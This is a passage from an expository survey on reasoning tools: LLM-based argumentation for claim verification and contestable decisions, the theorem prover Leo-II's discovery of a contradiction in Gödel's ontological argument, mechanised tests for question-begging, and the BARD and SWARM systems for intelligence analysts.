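| Medical exams | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical exams | GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 83% | 74% |

Adding arguments to the model's confidence changed accuracy by two points at most, while removing that confidence lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. The verdict follows from the scores by a known formula, so Freedman and colleagues call the arguments a faithful explanation. But one of those scores is the model's unexplained confidence in the claim, and most of the accuracy seems to come from that score.

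Han and colleagues tried the method with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions. The model answered 74.4% correctly when asked directly and 65.7% with the argumentative method, although they tested only the weaker variant, which uses a neutral starting score. They then built their own version, which writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes its starting score from a second model that specialises in decisions. It answered 78.4% correctly, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone.

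The formula helped somewhat in their system, since accuracy was only 75.1% when a language model, instead of the formula, gave the verdict from the same arguments, links and scores. The gains came mostly where the second model had been unsure. When it was already at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

The same researchers used Dung's grounded rule to sort evidence from web searches. Each passage counted as an argument, and when two passages contradicted each other, the more credible one attacked the other. When the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus, the model's answer with ordinary search results was yes. A headline described a burn, but the body of the same report gave vomiting as the cause of the tear. The body had the higher credibility score, so it defeated the headline, and the model's answer changed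 to no, which was correct. Such cases were uncommon. Across three test sets, the rule accepted every passage for between 73% and 94% of the questions, so it gave no help in choosing among them.

### Contesting a decision

Since these systems are at best slightly more accurate than simpler methods, much of the case for them is their contestability. A user who thinks the system has made a mistake can challenge the argument responsible, and the program recalculates the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application for this, in which users can change the confidence in an argument with a slider or add their own arguments.

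Freedman and colleagues proved that, under their formula, raising the starting strength of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final score, and raising the starting strength of an argument against it never increases the score. A user who argues with a chatbot has no such guarantee. In their example, the system had wrongly labelled a claim false because of an objection with a strength of 0.9. The researchers spotted a fallacy in the objection and lowered its strength to 0.5, which changed the label to true.

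This guarantee also holds when the user is wrong, so a user who lowers the strength of a sound objection will push the claim towards the wrong answer. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) studies which changes to the starting strengths would produce a desired outcome. That could show a careful user what a verdict depends on, but it could also show someone who wants a particular answer which starting strengths to change to get it.

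Corrections can also carry over to new cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system tested on advice about glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the clinical guidelines once and writes general arguments for and against each of nine treatments, with conditions for when each argument applies. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant details, a program drops the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and the formula scores the rest.

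The researchers compared ArgEval's scores for 360 invented patients with labels based on an oncologist's rules. The best versions of ArgEval matched 85% of the labels with one language model and 88% with another. When the same models answered directly, they matched 88% and 86%, respectively. The worst version of ArgEval matched 44%.

To demonstrate how the system's output could be contested, they took a version that matched 80% and examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a course of radiotherapy, too highly. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two definitions that affected surgery. Agreement over all the patients rose to 88%. This is a large gain from one case, but the people making the corrections had built the system and knew the right answer. A doctor's mistaken correction would also affect later patients.

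In all these demonstrations, the researchers did the contesting themselves. Freedman and colleagues (2024) left human evaluation to future work, as Dejl and colleagues (2026) did user studies of ArgEval, and the paper on ArgLLM-App reports no user trial. A proper test would involve planting errors in some of the arguments, then counting how many of the errors users fix and how many sound arguments they spoil.

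The closest evidence comes from *Graphionale*, whose 204 participants saw a model's reasons either as text or as an argument map. They couldn't change the verdict by editing the map, and no formula was involved. The maps made people better at judging when to trust the model on verbal problems, but worse on visual ones. Both times, people preferred the format that helped them less, so asking users whether they like a contestable system won't show whether it helps them.

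In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose showing users several options, ranked by a formula, with the evidence for and against each. They prefer this to starting from a single recommendation, which people may fixate on or dismiss without much thought. Their proposal is closer to Verheij's idea of an assistant, though users may well treat the top-ranked option as a recommendation anyway. The paper also leaves open whether small changes in the weights could reverse the ranking.

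### Who checks the attacks

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* points out that formal work on argumentation usually takes the arguments and attacks as given. Freedman and colleagues' system prompts the model for an attack and records the reply as one. The objection to the Kepler claim begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like a lack of information than evidence that there was no ban. The model still gave it a confidence score of 70%. This score is the only check on whether an attack really is one, and the same model produces it.

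Han and colleagues raised accuracy from 76.7% to 78.4% by scoring an argument's validity separately from its relevance to its target. This suggests that bad links between arguments and their targets do some harm. But a language model gives both scores, so it is still checking its own output.

Some extraction errors are also hard to see. In the ArgEval demonstration, the system had correctly stored the arguments against surgery and their conditions. It failed to recognise that this patient, whose tumour was in the thalamus, met those conditions, so it dropped the arguments. To catch the error, a doctor would have to notice that an objection was missing from the resulting graph.

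In *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation*, Vasileiou and Derendiaeva (2026) use a model to extract arguments from disaster-planning documents and fixed rules to decide which arguments attack which. Under one rule, a passage about managing the public, with verbs such as "inform" or "educate", attacks a passage about involving the public, with verbs such as "share" or "co-decide". Users can trace every attack to the rule behind it and edit the graph if they disagree. They may often disagree with this rule, since an agency can both inform the public and share decisions with it.

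Two researchers annotated 100 excerpts from four countries by hand to compare with the system's results. They tested the attack rules on arguments from these annotations, so mistakes the model makes in extracting arguments don't affect that part of the evaluation. The annotators used the same categories of attack as the rules, so close agreement would show that the program applies those categories as intended, but not that the passages really conflict.

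## A theorem prover finds a contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from concepts alone. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote one in the notation of modern logic. Its axioms contradict each other, but nobody reported this for more than forty years. A program called Leo-II found the contradiction in 2013. A theorem prover like Leo-II works on the premises and definitions inside an argument and searches for proofs by itself, whereas Dung's framework treats each argument as a unit without parts.

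In spring 1970, Gödel met the logician Dana Scott at Princeton and asked him in confidence to preserve some papers, including a very brief sketch of the argument, in case Gödel fell ill or died. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recount in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, without permission, as an amusing application of logic. Word spread quickly, and Scott is still embarrassed about it. A fuller manuscript dated 1970 later turned up among Gödel's papers. One of its definitions lacks a clause that Scott's version has.

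### Possible worlds and positive properties

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one such world and necessary if it is true in all of them. Logicians often also specify which worlds are accessible from a given world, meaning which ones count as possible from its standpoint. "Necessarily, it rains" is then true in a world if it rains in every world accessible from it.

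Gödel leaves one term, "positive", undefined. It applies to properties, and the manuscript's other terms build on it. In the formulas, □ means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

| Term | Meaning in the 1970 manuscript | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| φ entails ψ | Necessarily, everything that has φ has ψ | □∀y [φ(y) → ψ(y)] |
| x is God-like | x has every positive property | ∀φ [φ is positive → φ(x)] |
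| φ is an essence of x | φ entails every property that x has | ∀ψ [ψ(x) → φ entails ψ] |
| x necessarily exists | For every essence of x, there is necessarily something that has it | ∀φ [φ is an essence of x → □∃y φ(y)] |

Three of Gödel's axioms are enough for the contradiction:

- **Opposites:** of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
- **Existence:** necessary existence is a positive property.
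- **Inheritance:** whatever a positive property entails is also positive.

### Deriving the contradiction

The trouble comes from properties that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself.

1. In no world does anything differ from itself. The statement "everything that differs from itself is a dragon" therefore has no exceptions in any world, and logicians count it as true. So self-difference entails being a dragon and, in the same way, every other property.
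2. To be an essence of a thing, a property only has to entail all the properties the thing has. Self-difference does this for everything, so it is an essence of everything. The manuscript doesn't require a thing to have its own essence.
3. Suppose something necessarily exists in Gödel's sense. Then in every accessible world, something has each of its essences. One of them is self-difference, so something in those worlds differs from itself, which is impossible. Nothing, then, can have necessary existence.
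4. Necessary existence is now another property that nothing can have, so it too entails every property, including self-difference.
5. Necessary existence is positive, by the existence axiom. By inheritance, so is self-difference.
6. Self-difference also entails its own opposite, being identical to oneself, so by inheritance that is positive as well. The opposites axiom forbids this.

The derivation hardly depends on how one understands necessity. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, lists everything the proof uses, which is only the three axioms and the assumption that at least one world exists. Step 3 fails in a world from which no world is accessible, because any statement is then true in "every accessible world". But in such a world every property entails every other, so inheritance makes them all positive, which directly contradicts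 the opposites axiom.

Gödel's 1970 axioms are inconsistent, so any conclusion follows from them, including both that a God-like being exists and that none does. The argument is valid, but it can't be sound because its axioms can't all be true.

### Who found what

Leo-II's logic has no symbol for necessity, so Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo, who ran the experiments, first had to find a way to express it. In their translation, a statement stands for the set of worlds in which it is true, and "necessarily φ" is true in a world if φ is true in every world accessible from that world.

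The researchers began with Scott's version. A program called Nitpick looked for a model, a small imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true, and found one. When they left out the clause that Scott had added, Nitpick found none. Benzmüller (2022) explains in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* that this suggested trying to derive a contradiction, and Leo-II derived one.

The hard part for a program is choosing a property, because the axioms apply to all properties and don't indicate that self-difference is the useful one. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, describe Leo-II's key step as "blind-guessing" because one of its rules simply substituted "is not identical to itself" for a variable.

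Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that they took a long time to understand and verify Leo-II's formal refutation, and that they had to reconstruct it in the proof assistant Isabelle. They published their explanation of the refutation in 2016, three years after the discovery.

The philosopher Robert Adams had already come close to finding the contradiction. In his introduction to the manuscript in Gödel's collected works, he noted that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything. He saw that this had undesirable consequences but did not say that the axioms were inconsistent. Scott had removed the contradiction without knowing about it when he added the requirement that a thing have its own essence, because it seemed natural. Benzmüller and Scott point out that the same requirement appears in Gödel's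 earlier notes. Kanckos and Lethen, who transcribed three versions of the proof from Gödel's papers, discuss these notes in *The Development of Gödel's Ontological Proof* (2019). It is not known whether Gödel later dropped the requirement on purpose.

Chow (2022), in *Odifreddi*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, therefore gives the program limited credit. People already knew that the argument had a problem as literally stated and how to repair it, but the program showed how bad the problem was. That seems fair, although it is a big difference. A reader of Adams would have known that the definition of essence was odd, but not that the axioms could be used to prove any statement.

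In a 2026 study, Benzmüller repeated the work in Lean, using the language model Claude to help write the proofs. A comparison program found that all 548 pairs of formal statements matched the earlier Isabelle versions, and Lean checked every proof, so the results don't depend on Claude's reliability. But the comparison can only show that the Lean version is faithful to the Isabelle version, not that either expresses what Gödel meant.

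In the earlier work, provers had reported proofs of five statements, but Isabelle could not reconstruct those proofs, so Benzmüller and Scott did not count them as verified. Benzmüller proved all five statements in Lean.

### Scott's repair and the rest of the proof

In Scott's version, φ is an essence of x if *x has φ* and φ entails every property that x has. Nothing differs from itself, so self-difference is no longer an essence of anything, and the derivation stops at step 2.

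Nitpick's model of the repaired axioms contains one world and one thing. Only two properties can be distinguished in it, one that the thing has and one that it lacks. The first is positive and the second is not. The thing therefore has every positive property, so it is God-like, and all the axioms are true. No model can make contradictory axioms true, so this one shows that the repaired axioms are consistent. It is not evidence that they are true of the actual world, which contains more than one thing.

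Benzmüller and Scott also removed the contradiction another way, by leaving the definition of essence alone and changing entailment so that an impossible property no longer entails anything. Nitpick found two models of these axioms. In one, self-difference is positive and there is no God-like being. A further axiom about combining positive properties, which the proof needs anyway, rules this model out. Both repairs are consistent, so a program can't determine which one Gödel would have accepted. This is Govier's problem with missing premises again. Here the evidence about what the author meant comes from an archive, where the earlier notes favour Scott's repair.

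Repairing the definition removes the contradiction, but the provers still could not show that a God-like being is possible. They also needed a footnote in which Gödel extends one of the axioms, so that a combination of any number of positive properties is positive. Being God-like is the combination of all positive properties, so it is positive. Scott instead took it as an axiom that being God-like is positive.

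Every positive property is possible, because an impossible one would entail self-difference, which would then be positive too. So a God-like being exists in at least one accessible world. Such a being has only positive properties. If it had one that was not positive, the opposite would be positive, and the being would have to have that too. By another axiom, positive properties are positive in every accessible world, so any God-like being in those worlds has all the same properties. Being God-like is therefore an essence of any God-like being. Since necessary existence is positive, a God-like being has it, and so one must exist in every world accessible from its own.

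Concluding that a God-like being exists in the actual world takes one more assumption, that if a world is accessible from ours, then ours is accessible from it. Without it, Nitpick finds a counterexample with two worlds. The actual world has no God-like being, but the other world does, and the actual world is not accessible from that world.

### Why every truth becomes necessary

Scott's axioms imply that every true statement is necessarily true, a result that logicians call modal collapse and many philosophers find hard to accept. Suppose it rained in Princeton today. Then everything in this world, including the God-like being, has the property of *being such that it rained in Princeton today*. Being God-like entails every property that a God-like being has, so in every accessible world, any God-like being has this property too. There is necessarily a God-like being, so it rained in Princeton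 today in every accessible world. The same reasoning works for any true statement. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed this long before the provers confirmed it.

Critics object that nobody could then have acted differently, which seems to leave no room for free will. They have tried to block the derivation in different places. C. Anthony Anderson weakens the opposites axiom, so that a property and its opposite may both fail to be positive, and adjusts the definitions to match. Kirchner and colleagues report that provers confirmed Anderson's version, but it allows several God-like beings that differ only in these neutral properties. Melvin Fitting applies "positive" only to properties that the same individuals have in every world. This also avoids the collapse, but it gives "positive" an unusual meaning, since an honest person could not have been dishonest if honesty were positive.

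Others blame the assumption that every sentence yields a property. A review essay in Inference traces the collapse to this assumption together with the opposites axiom. The assumption has the odd result that the weather in Princeton counts among God's properties.

Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, defend the collapse as something Gödel wanted. They argue that the weaker versions give up the idea of God as a maximum, which was essential to Gödel. They also quote a note in which Gödel considers the principle that a thing has all its properties necessarily, and writes that it "should follow first from the existence of God" and should not be a premise. The note is good evidence that Gödel foresaw the collapse and did not mind it, but it gives no reason for anyone else to accept the collapse.

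### What the computers had checked

In autumn 2013, the press reported the experiments as a proof of God's existence. *Two Germans with a MacBook prove that God exists* (2013), a sceptical post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, collected some of the coverage and quoted Benzmüller telling Spiegel Online that "all this stuff can be proven automatically in a few seconds" on an ordinary notebook. The blogger thought the result must be wrong, because logic without data can't establish that God exists. An ABC report was more careful and ended with a prediction that the work would win over few atheists.

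The computers had in fact checked that Scott's conclusion follows from Scott's axioms. In the title of the paper behind the reports, *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013), "proof" has the logician's sense of a derivation from axioms. The blogger was right that this leaves the existence of God open, but the derivation was correct. The axioms in Gödel's own version, however, could not all be true.

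A prover doesn't use the ordinary meaning of "positive" either. Benzmüller and Scott show this by rewriting the axioms for negative properties and defining an Evil-like being as one that has every negative property. The same reasoning then proves that an Evil-like being necessarily exists. Its properties are identical to those of the God-like being, with only the labels changed. Anyone who accepts one set of axioms and rejects the other must do so because of what "positive" means, which the manuscript doesn't define.

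The term "necessary existence" can also mislead readers. *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof* objects that Gödel's version is much stronger than the ordinary notion. Suppose that the number seven exists in every possible world and is somebody's favourite number. Any essence of seven has to entail being somebody's favourite. In a world without people, nothing is anybody's favourite, so nothing there has that essence. Seven would therefore fail Gödel's definition of necessary existence even though it exists in every world.

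Philosophers also dispute the step meant to show that a God-like being is possible. *A patch to the possibility part of Gödel's Ontological Proof* argues that Gödel's reasoning relies on implausible assumptions about value. It offers a better proof that positive properties are possible, but concludes that the possibility of a God-like being still rests on a doubtful assumption.

Computers can at least make it easier to see which assumptions the argument depends on. With their help, Benzmüller reduced the theory to three axioms: self-difference is not positive, whatever a positive property entails is positive, and being God-like is positive. According to *The Ontological Argument*, a page in the TPTP library of problems for theorem provers, this version avoids modal collapse. "Entails" is weaker here and only means that everything that has the one property in fact has the other. If nothing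 were God-like, being God-like would entail self-difference, which would then be positive, contradicting the first axiom. So something is God-like. But the first two axioms already guarantee that every positive property belongs to something, so someone who doubts that there is a God-like being has an equally good reason to doubt that being God-like is "positive".

### Whether a premise begs the question

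An argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, looks for this fault in the eleventh-century ontological argument of Anselm of Canterbury. He uses PVS, a program of the kind engineers use to verify software designs. Anselm says that we can conceive of something than which nothing is greater. If it didn't exist in reality, we could conceive of something greater, namely a thing just like it that does exist. So it exists in reality.

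The philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had published a formal version in 1991. In Rushby's rendering, it comes down to this:

```
background:  Of any two different beings, one is greater than the other.
premise 1:   There is a being than which none is greater.
premise 2:   If a being does not exist in reality, some being is greater than it.
conclusion:  The being than which none is greater exists in reality.
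```

Rushby proposes three tests. A premise *strictly* begs the question if it is equivalent to the conclusion once one has accepted the other premises. With *Q* for the suspect premise, *P* for the others and *C* for the conclusion, this means that a program can prove

$$P \vdash C \leftrightarrow Q$$

Premise 2 fails this test because it helps to prove the conclusion and also follows from it. Suppose the greatest being exists in reality, and take any being that doesn't. These are two different beings, so one is greater than the other. Nothing is greater than the greatest being, so it must be greater than the unreal one. Every unreal being therefore has some being greater than it, as premise 2 states.

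A premise *weakly* begs the question if adding a modest assumption makes it equivalent to the conclusion. Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter think Anselm meant only "something than which nothing is greater", which need not be unique, so their version drops the background assumption. Premise 2 then no longer follows from the conclusion, because it could be that no being is greater than any other. Restoring the assumption makes the two equivalent again.

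Finally, a premise *indirectly* begs the question if it supplies exactly what the proof still needs after the routine steps. Eder and Ramharter consider replacing premise 2 with the claim that anything that exists in reality is greater than anything that doesn't. When Rushby runs the proof without this claim, it stalls in PVS with one real being, one unreal being and the task of showing that the real one is greater. The new premise is a general statement of that missing step, and it looks reverse-engineered to Rushby. The philosopher Douglas Walton objected that the premise seems to make a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore.

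Rushby also notes that premise 2 is equivalent to "any being than which none is greater exists in reality". With this wording, the proof doesn't depend on what "greater" means, so one could substitute "the most perfect island" and prove that such an island exists. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo mocked the original argument in this way.

Oppenheimer and Zalta rejected the charge, and Rushby answers them in an updated version of the paper. They object that begging the question is a fault of arguments, while Rushby attributes it to single premises. Rushby replies that philosophers have routinely said that particular premises beg the question, including in the debate about Anselm. Their more serious objection is that the strict test fails a premise in an argument that hardly anyone would call circular: "A if and only if B; B if and only if C; therefore C if and only if A". The second premise fails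 because, given the first, it is equivalent to the conclusion. Rushby accepts that the tests don't discriminate well enough. In some versions they also flag the harmless premise that there is something than which none is greater, which the proof needs.

So the tests are best used to find suspicious premises for people to examine. Eder and Ramharter point out that the premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion in some form. Whether this is a fault depends on whether someone could reasonably accept the premises before accepting the conclusion, and a program has no information about why people believe things.

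Kirchner and colleagues report that when Oppenheimer and Zalta used the theorem prover Prover9 on their reconstruction of Anselm's argument, it derived the conclusion from just one of the three premises. This leaves a defender with less to justify, but the conclusion then depends entirely on that premise.

### Provers in other philosophy

Philosophers have also used theorem provers to find errors in less famous work. Kirchner and colleagues describe how Branden Fitelson and Zalta used Prover9 to find a mistake in a theorem about Plato's Forms, which a paper co-written by Zalta had left as an exercise. Later, Daniel Kirchner put Zalta's theory of abstract objects into Isabelle and found that a gap in its rules for forming expressions could let back in a paradox the theory was supposed to exclude. The solution was to accept that some well-formed expressions don't refer to anything. *Computer-Assisted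 Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, by Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, describes how provers helped clarify a dispute between Anderson and Hájek, who had each revised Gödel's argument.

These successes depend on the subject already being close to a formal language, and few philosophical arguments are. Zalta's theory and Gödel's argument already had explicit axioms, so the translation was short, and researchers could test several readings of the unclear parts. For example, Benzmüller and Scott derived the contradiction both when "everything" covers only what exists in a given world and when it covers all possible individuals.

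Automated provers need little time once they have the axioms. Benzmüller turned the study of Gödel's and Scott's versions into 294 theorems for such provers, and six programs together proved 227 of them within ten seconds each. None of the programs proved any of 45 further statements that the original study had refuted or left open. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes a course that ends with Gödel's argument, where students expose the contradiction in the 1970 axioms using tools they first met on a logic puzzle.

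Benzmüller wrote in 2022 that this work still requires a philosopher or theologian who knows the subject, a logician who can operate the tools, and the provers. He hoped that the logician would become less necessary. Claude's work on the Lean proofs is a step in that direction, though it started from definitions that Benzmüller and Scott had already chosen.

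## Intelligence analysts reasoning in teams with Bayesian networks

Intelligence analysts have to judge how likely it is that a country is building a weapon, often from informants who may be mistaken or lying, and explain the judgement to people who will act on it. A Bayesian network suits this work better than a theorem prover, because it updates probabilities as evidence comes in. A theorem prover can show that Gödel's axioms contradict each other because those axioms involve no probabilities, but analysts seldom have premises like that. Between 2017 and 2020, a US agency paid for research into whether teams could reason better with Bayesian networks and with other software.

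### The Iraq reports and the CREATE programme

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies reported that the country had mobile biological weapons facilities. Nearly all their information about these came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, recounts in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) that people discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and that policymakers never received the evidence of Curveball's fabrications.

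A 2004 law required better standards of reasoning in intelligence reports. Agencies also trained their analysts in "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to prevent common errors, such as noticing only evidence that fits what one already believes. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) gives the Iraq reports as an example of the failures that led IARPA to look for better techniques. Its programme CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) funded software that would let analysts use such techniques in groups.

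According to ExecutiveGov, four universities led the teams that won contracts: Monash and Melbourne in Australia, and Syracuse and George Mason in the United States. Their systems divided the work between people and software in different ways. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes one in which users developed an argument, the program drafted a report from it, and the users edited the draft to make it clearer and more persuasive.

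IARPA wanted the quality of reasoning to improve by at least 0.25 standard deviations in the first phase and by a full standard deviation in the third. This was ambitious, since one meta-analysis estimated that a semester of argument mapping produces a gain of at most about 0.6 standard deviations over other courses.

### Building a network in six steps

Monash's system was called BARD, for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, present it as a way for people with little training to build a Bayesian network together. The work has six steps:

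1. Analysts study the problem and identify the hypotheses, the evidence and other relevant factors.
2. They choose the variables for the network.
3. They draw arrows from causes to effects.
4. They enter the probabilities, such as how likely a test is to come back positive if the suspect is innocent.
5. They enter evidence, see how the other probabilities change and check whether the results make sense.
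6. They write a report, using a template and some sentences that BARD generates from the network.

At each step, analysts first work alone and can't see anyone else's work until they have published their own. Then they can read the other versions, discuss them and revise. They can also go back to earlier steps, so someone who discovers a missing variable while writing the report can still add it.

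This rule is adapted from the Delphi method, in which the members of a group answer a question anonymously, see each other's answers and then reconsider. A facilitator keeps the discussion on track and combines the answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or stubborn member to dominate, and answering before seeing other answers prevents everyone from starting with the same person's idea. In traditional Delphi, members wait while the facilitator collects each round of answers, whereas BARD's users see their colleagues' work as soon as they have published their own. This is faster, but BARD's designers acknowledge that it could bring back some of the social pressure Delphi is supposed to remove.

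### Explaining away

Working out what follows from a network can be surprisingly difficult to do unaided, even with two possible causes and one effect.

Suppose a garden sprinkler runs on 30% of nights and it rains on 20%, independently of each other. Either one is enough to wet the lawn, and nothing else does. In 100 typical nights, the possibilities are:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 6 | 24 |
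| Sprinkler off | 14 | 56 |

Someone finds the lawn wet in the morning. That rules out the 56 nights with neither cause and leaves 44, on 30 of which the sprinkler ran. Its probability has risen from 30% to 68%. A neighbour then mentions that it rained. This leaves only the 20 rainy nights, and the sprinkler ran on 6 of those, so the probability goes back to 30%. With *S* for the sprinkler, *R* for rain and *W* for the wet lawn:

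$$P(S \mid W) = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.30}{0.44} \approx 0.68, \qquad P(S \mid W, R) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.2} = 0.30$$

Researchers call this "explaining away". Once rain accounts for the wet lawn, the lawn is no longer evidence about the sprinkler. The BARD team's psychologists found in earlier experiments that people have trouble readjusting their probabilities in such cases. People may also fail to see that the wet lawn made *both* causes more likely, raising the probability of rain, for example, from 20% to 45%.

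An argumentation framework would reject the argument "the lawn is wet, so the sprinkler was on" because the rain defeats it. Rejecting the argument is correct, but a reader might conclude that the sprinkler was off, when the Bayesian network still gives a 30% chance that it was on.

BARD's training course has a more realistic example, in which Sam, an Olympic swimmer, tests positive for a banned drug. About 1% of swimmers take such drugs. The test misses 5% of users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. After one positive sample, the probability that Sam cheated is only 32%, because there are far more honest swimmers than cheats. A second positive sample raises it to 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms that Sam was taking a permitted medicine, M879, which can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%. The medicine could explain both positive results, so the second one is much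 weaker confirmation than it seemed.

### What the BARD trial found

*Individuals vs. BARD* reports the only trial of the complete system to produce usable results. The trial began with 256 people, whom the researchers recruited through social media and student groups rather than from intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned 198 of them to 25 teams that used BARD, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, each team or individual wrote reports on three problems. Six graders gave points for correct answers and for specific observations that a good justification should include.

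| Problem | Main difficulty | Advantage of BARD teams (Glass's Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | Updating probabilities on evidence; partly a training exercise | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | Explaining away | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Pieces of evidence that depend on each other | 1.4 |

On average, the teams earned 41% of the available points and the individuals 17%. Both figures are low partly because people don't usually write down every relevant observation, even when their reasoning is correct.

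In some respects, the trial put BARD at a disadvantage. The researchers taught the individuals pen-and-paper methods that intelligence analysts don't normally learn and that were sufficient to solve all three problems. Individuals also had a week for each report, whereas the teams in practice did all their work on the evening of their two-hour session. Some of the best individuals seem to have broken the rules by using other Bayesian methods or tools.

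The markers didn't know who had written each report, but BARD's template gave its reports a recognisable layout. To check for bias, the researchers disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group. They found no effect on the marks.

About half of the participants dropped out. The researchers scored 44 individuals and 25 teams on the first problem, but only 23 individuals and 21 teams on the last. A team could still submit a report after losing members, but each individual who left meant one fewer report. If weaker individuals were more likely to leave, as the researchers suspect, their departure would have raised the control group's average and made BARD look less effective.

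A more serious problem is that the BARD users worked in teams, while everyone without BARD worked alone. About five people on average contributed to each team's report, and groups often do better than individuals. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022) compared written answers from teams of different sizes on the Melbourne platform. Raters preferred the reasoning of 21-person teams to that of 5-person teams 82% of the time, equivalent to an effect size of 1.29. There were only four teams of each size, but the result suggests that team size alone can make a large difference.

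Two other experiments by the BARD team tried to separate the effects of BARD's parts. In one, people used BARD on their own, while the control group had Microsoft Word and general advice on critical thinking. The BARD users earned 48% of the points and the control group 32%, a Glass's Δ of 0.8. When the researchers counted only the answers to explicit questions, not the justifications, the effect was 1.4. This is good evidence that building a network helps with such problems even without a team.

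The other experiment tested the Delphi part. People chose the variables and arrows for a network, looked at versions that supposedly came from their teammates, and then revised their own. The revisions brought improvements of 0.5 to 1.3. The teammates were fictitious, and the researchers had selected the versions beforehand from earlier participants' work, so the feedback may have been more useful than a real team's.

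The average effect for teams was 1.7, about twice the 0.8 for people using BARD alone, and *Individuals vs. BARD* takes this as some evidence that teamwork adds to the benefit. The raw scores make this doubtful. Two of the three problems were the same in both experiments, yet the lone BARD users earned more points than the teams (48% against 41%). The teams' effect was larger mainly because their control group scored so poorly. The lone users worked in a laboratory for performance bonuses, which may explain their higher scores, but this difference also means that comparing the two experiments can't show what teamwork contributed.

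The researchers also chose problems they considered ideal for Bayesian networks, and the problem statements supplied the probabilities, so participants didn't have to estimate any. Estimating them may be the hardest part of step 4 in real intelligence work. The researchers expected BARD's advantage to grow when they added more evidence to a problem in its second week. It grew slightly in Kernel Error and not detectably in Cyberattack.

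The researchers scored only the reports, not the networks. If a team misplaced an arrow in its network, the program would have produced a wrong probability even though it calculated correctly. The trial can't show how often this happened, or how often someone noticed before the number went into the report, so it provides no rate of over-reliance.

Finally, the people who tested BARD had also built it. IARPA had arranged an independent test of all four CREATE systems, but the volunteers received no significant payment. So many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that IARPA ended the test early without any statistically useful data. During training, more people dropped out of the systems that took longer to learn, which is a bad sign for any method that requires busy analysts to take a course first.

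### SWARM and the value of arguing

The Melbourne system, SWARM, asked less of its users, who did not need to draw a diagram or fill in a table of probabilities. Tim van Gelder, who had designed Melbourne's argument mapping course, was one of the project's leaders. According to an article in the university's magazine Pursuit, the approach began with the observation that many people readily argue in online forums and draft documents together. On the platform, members of a group write their own analyses, then comment on each other's and rate them. They then edit the top-rated analysis into a final report.

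Van Gelder told GCN (2017), a magazine about government technology, that the aim was a well-reasoned analysis, not consensus, and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement". In Delphi, by contrast, a facilitator leads the group towards a reasoned consensus.

Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, tested SWARM with groups of professional analysts. The reports the analysts wrote on the platform were much better reasoned than those they produced with their organisations' usual methods (Cohen's *d* = 1.37). This suggests that analysts can improve a great deal without learning to build a formal model, though SWARM's designers do describe its procedure as a new structured technique called "Contending Analyses".

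BARD's higher numbers on some measures don't show that it works better than SWARM, because the trials used different problems, participants and comparisons. One strength of the SWARM trial is that its participants were the kind of people the software was meant for. BARD's problems had correct answers, which made them easier to score than the quality of reasoning in reports, which the SWARM trial measured. Both results come from the systems' own developers.

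SWARM has also been used outside intelligence. According to IARPA, about 100 researchers from Australia's eight leading universities used it in 2020 to analyse ways of relaxing Covid-19 restrictions, and delivered a report to the health minister after three weeks. This shows that a large group can use the platform under pressure, but not that the group's advice was better than a committee's would have been.

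### An official technique that didn't help

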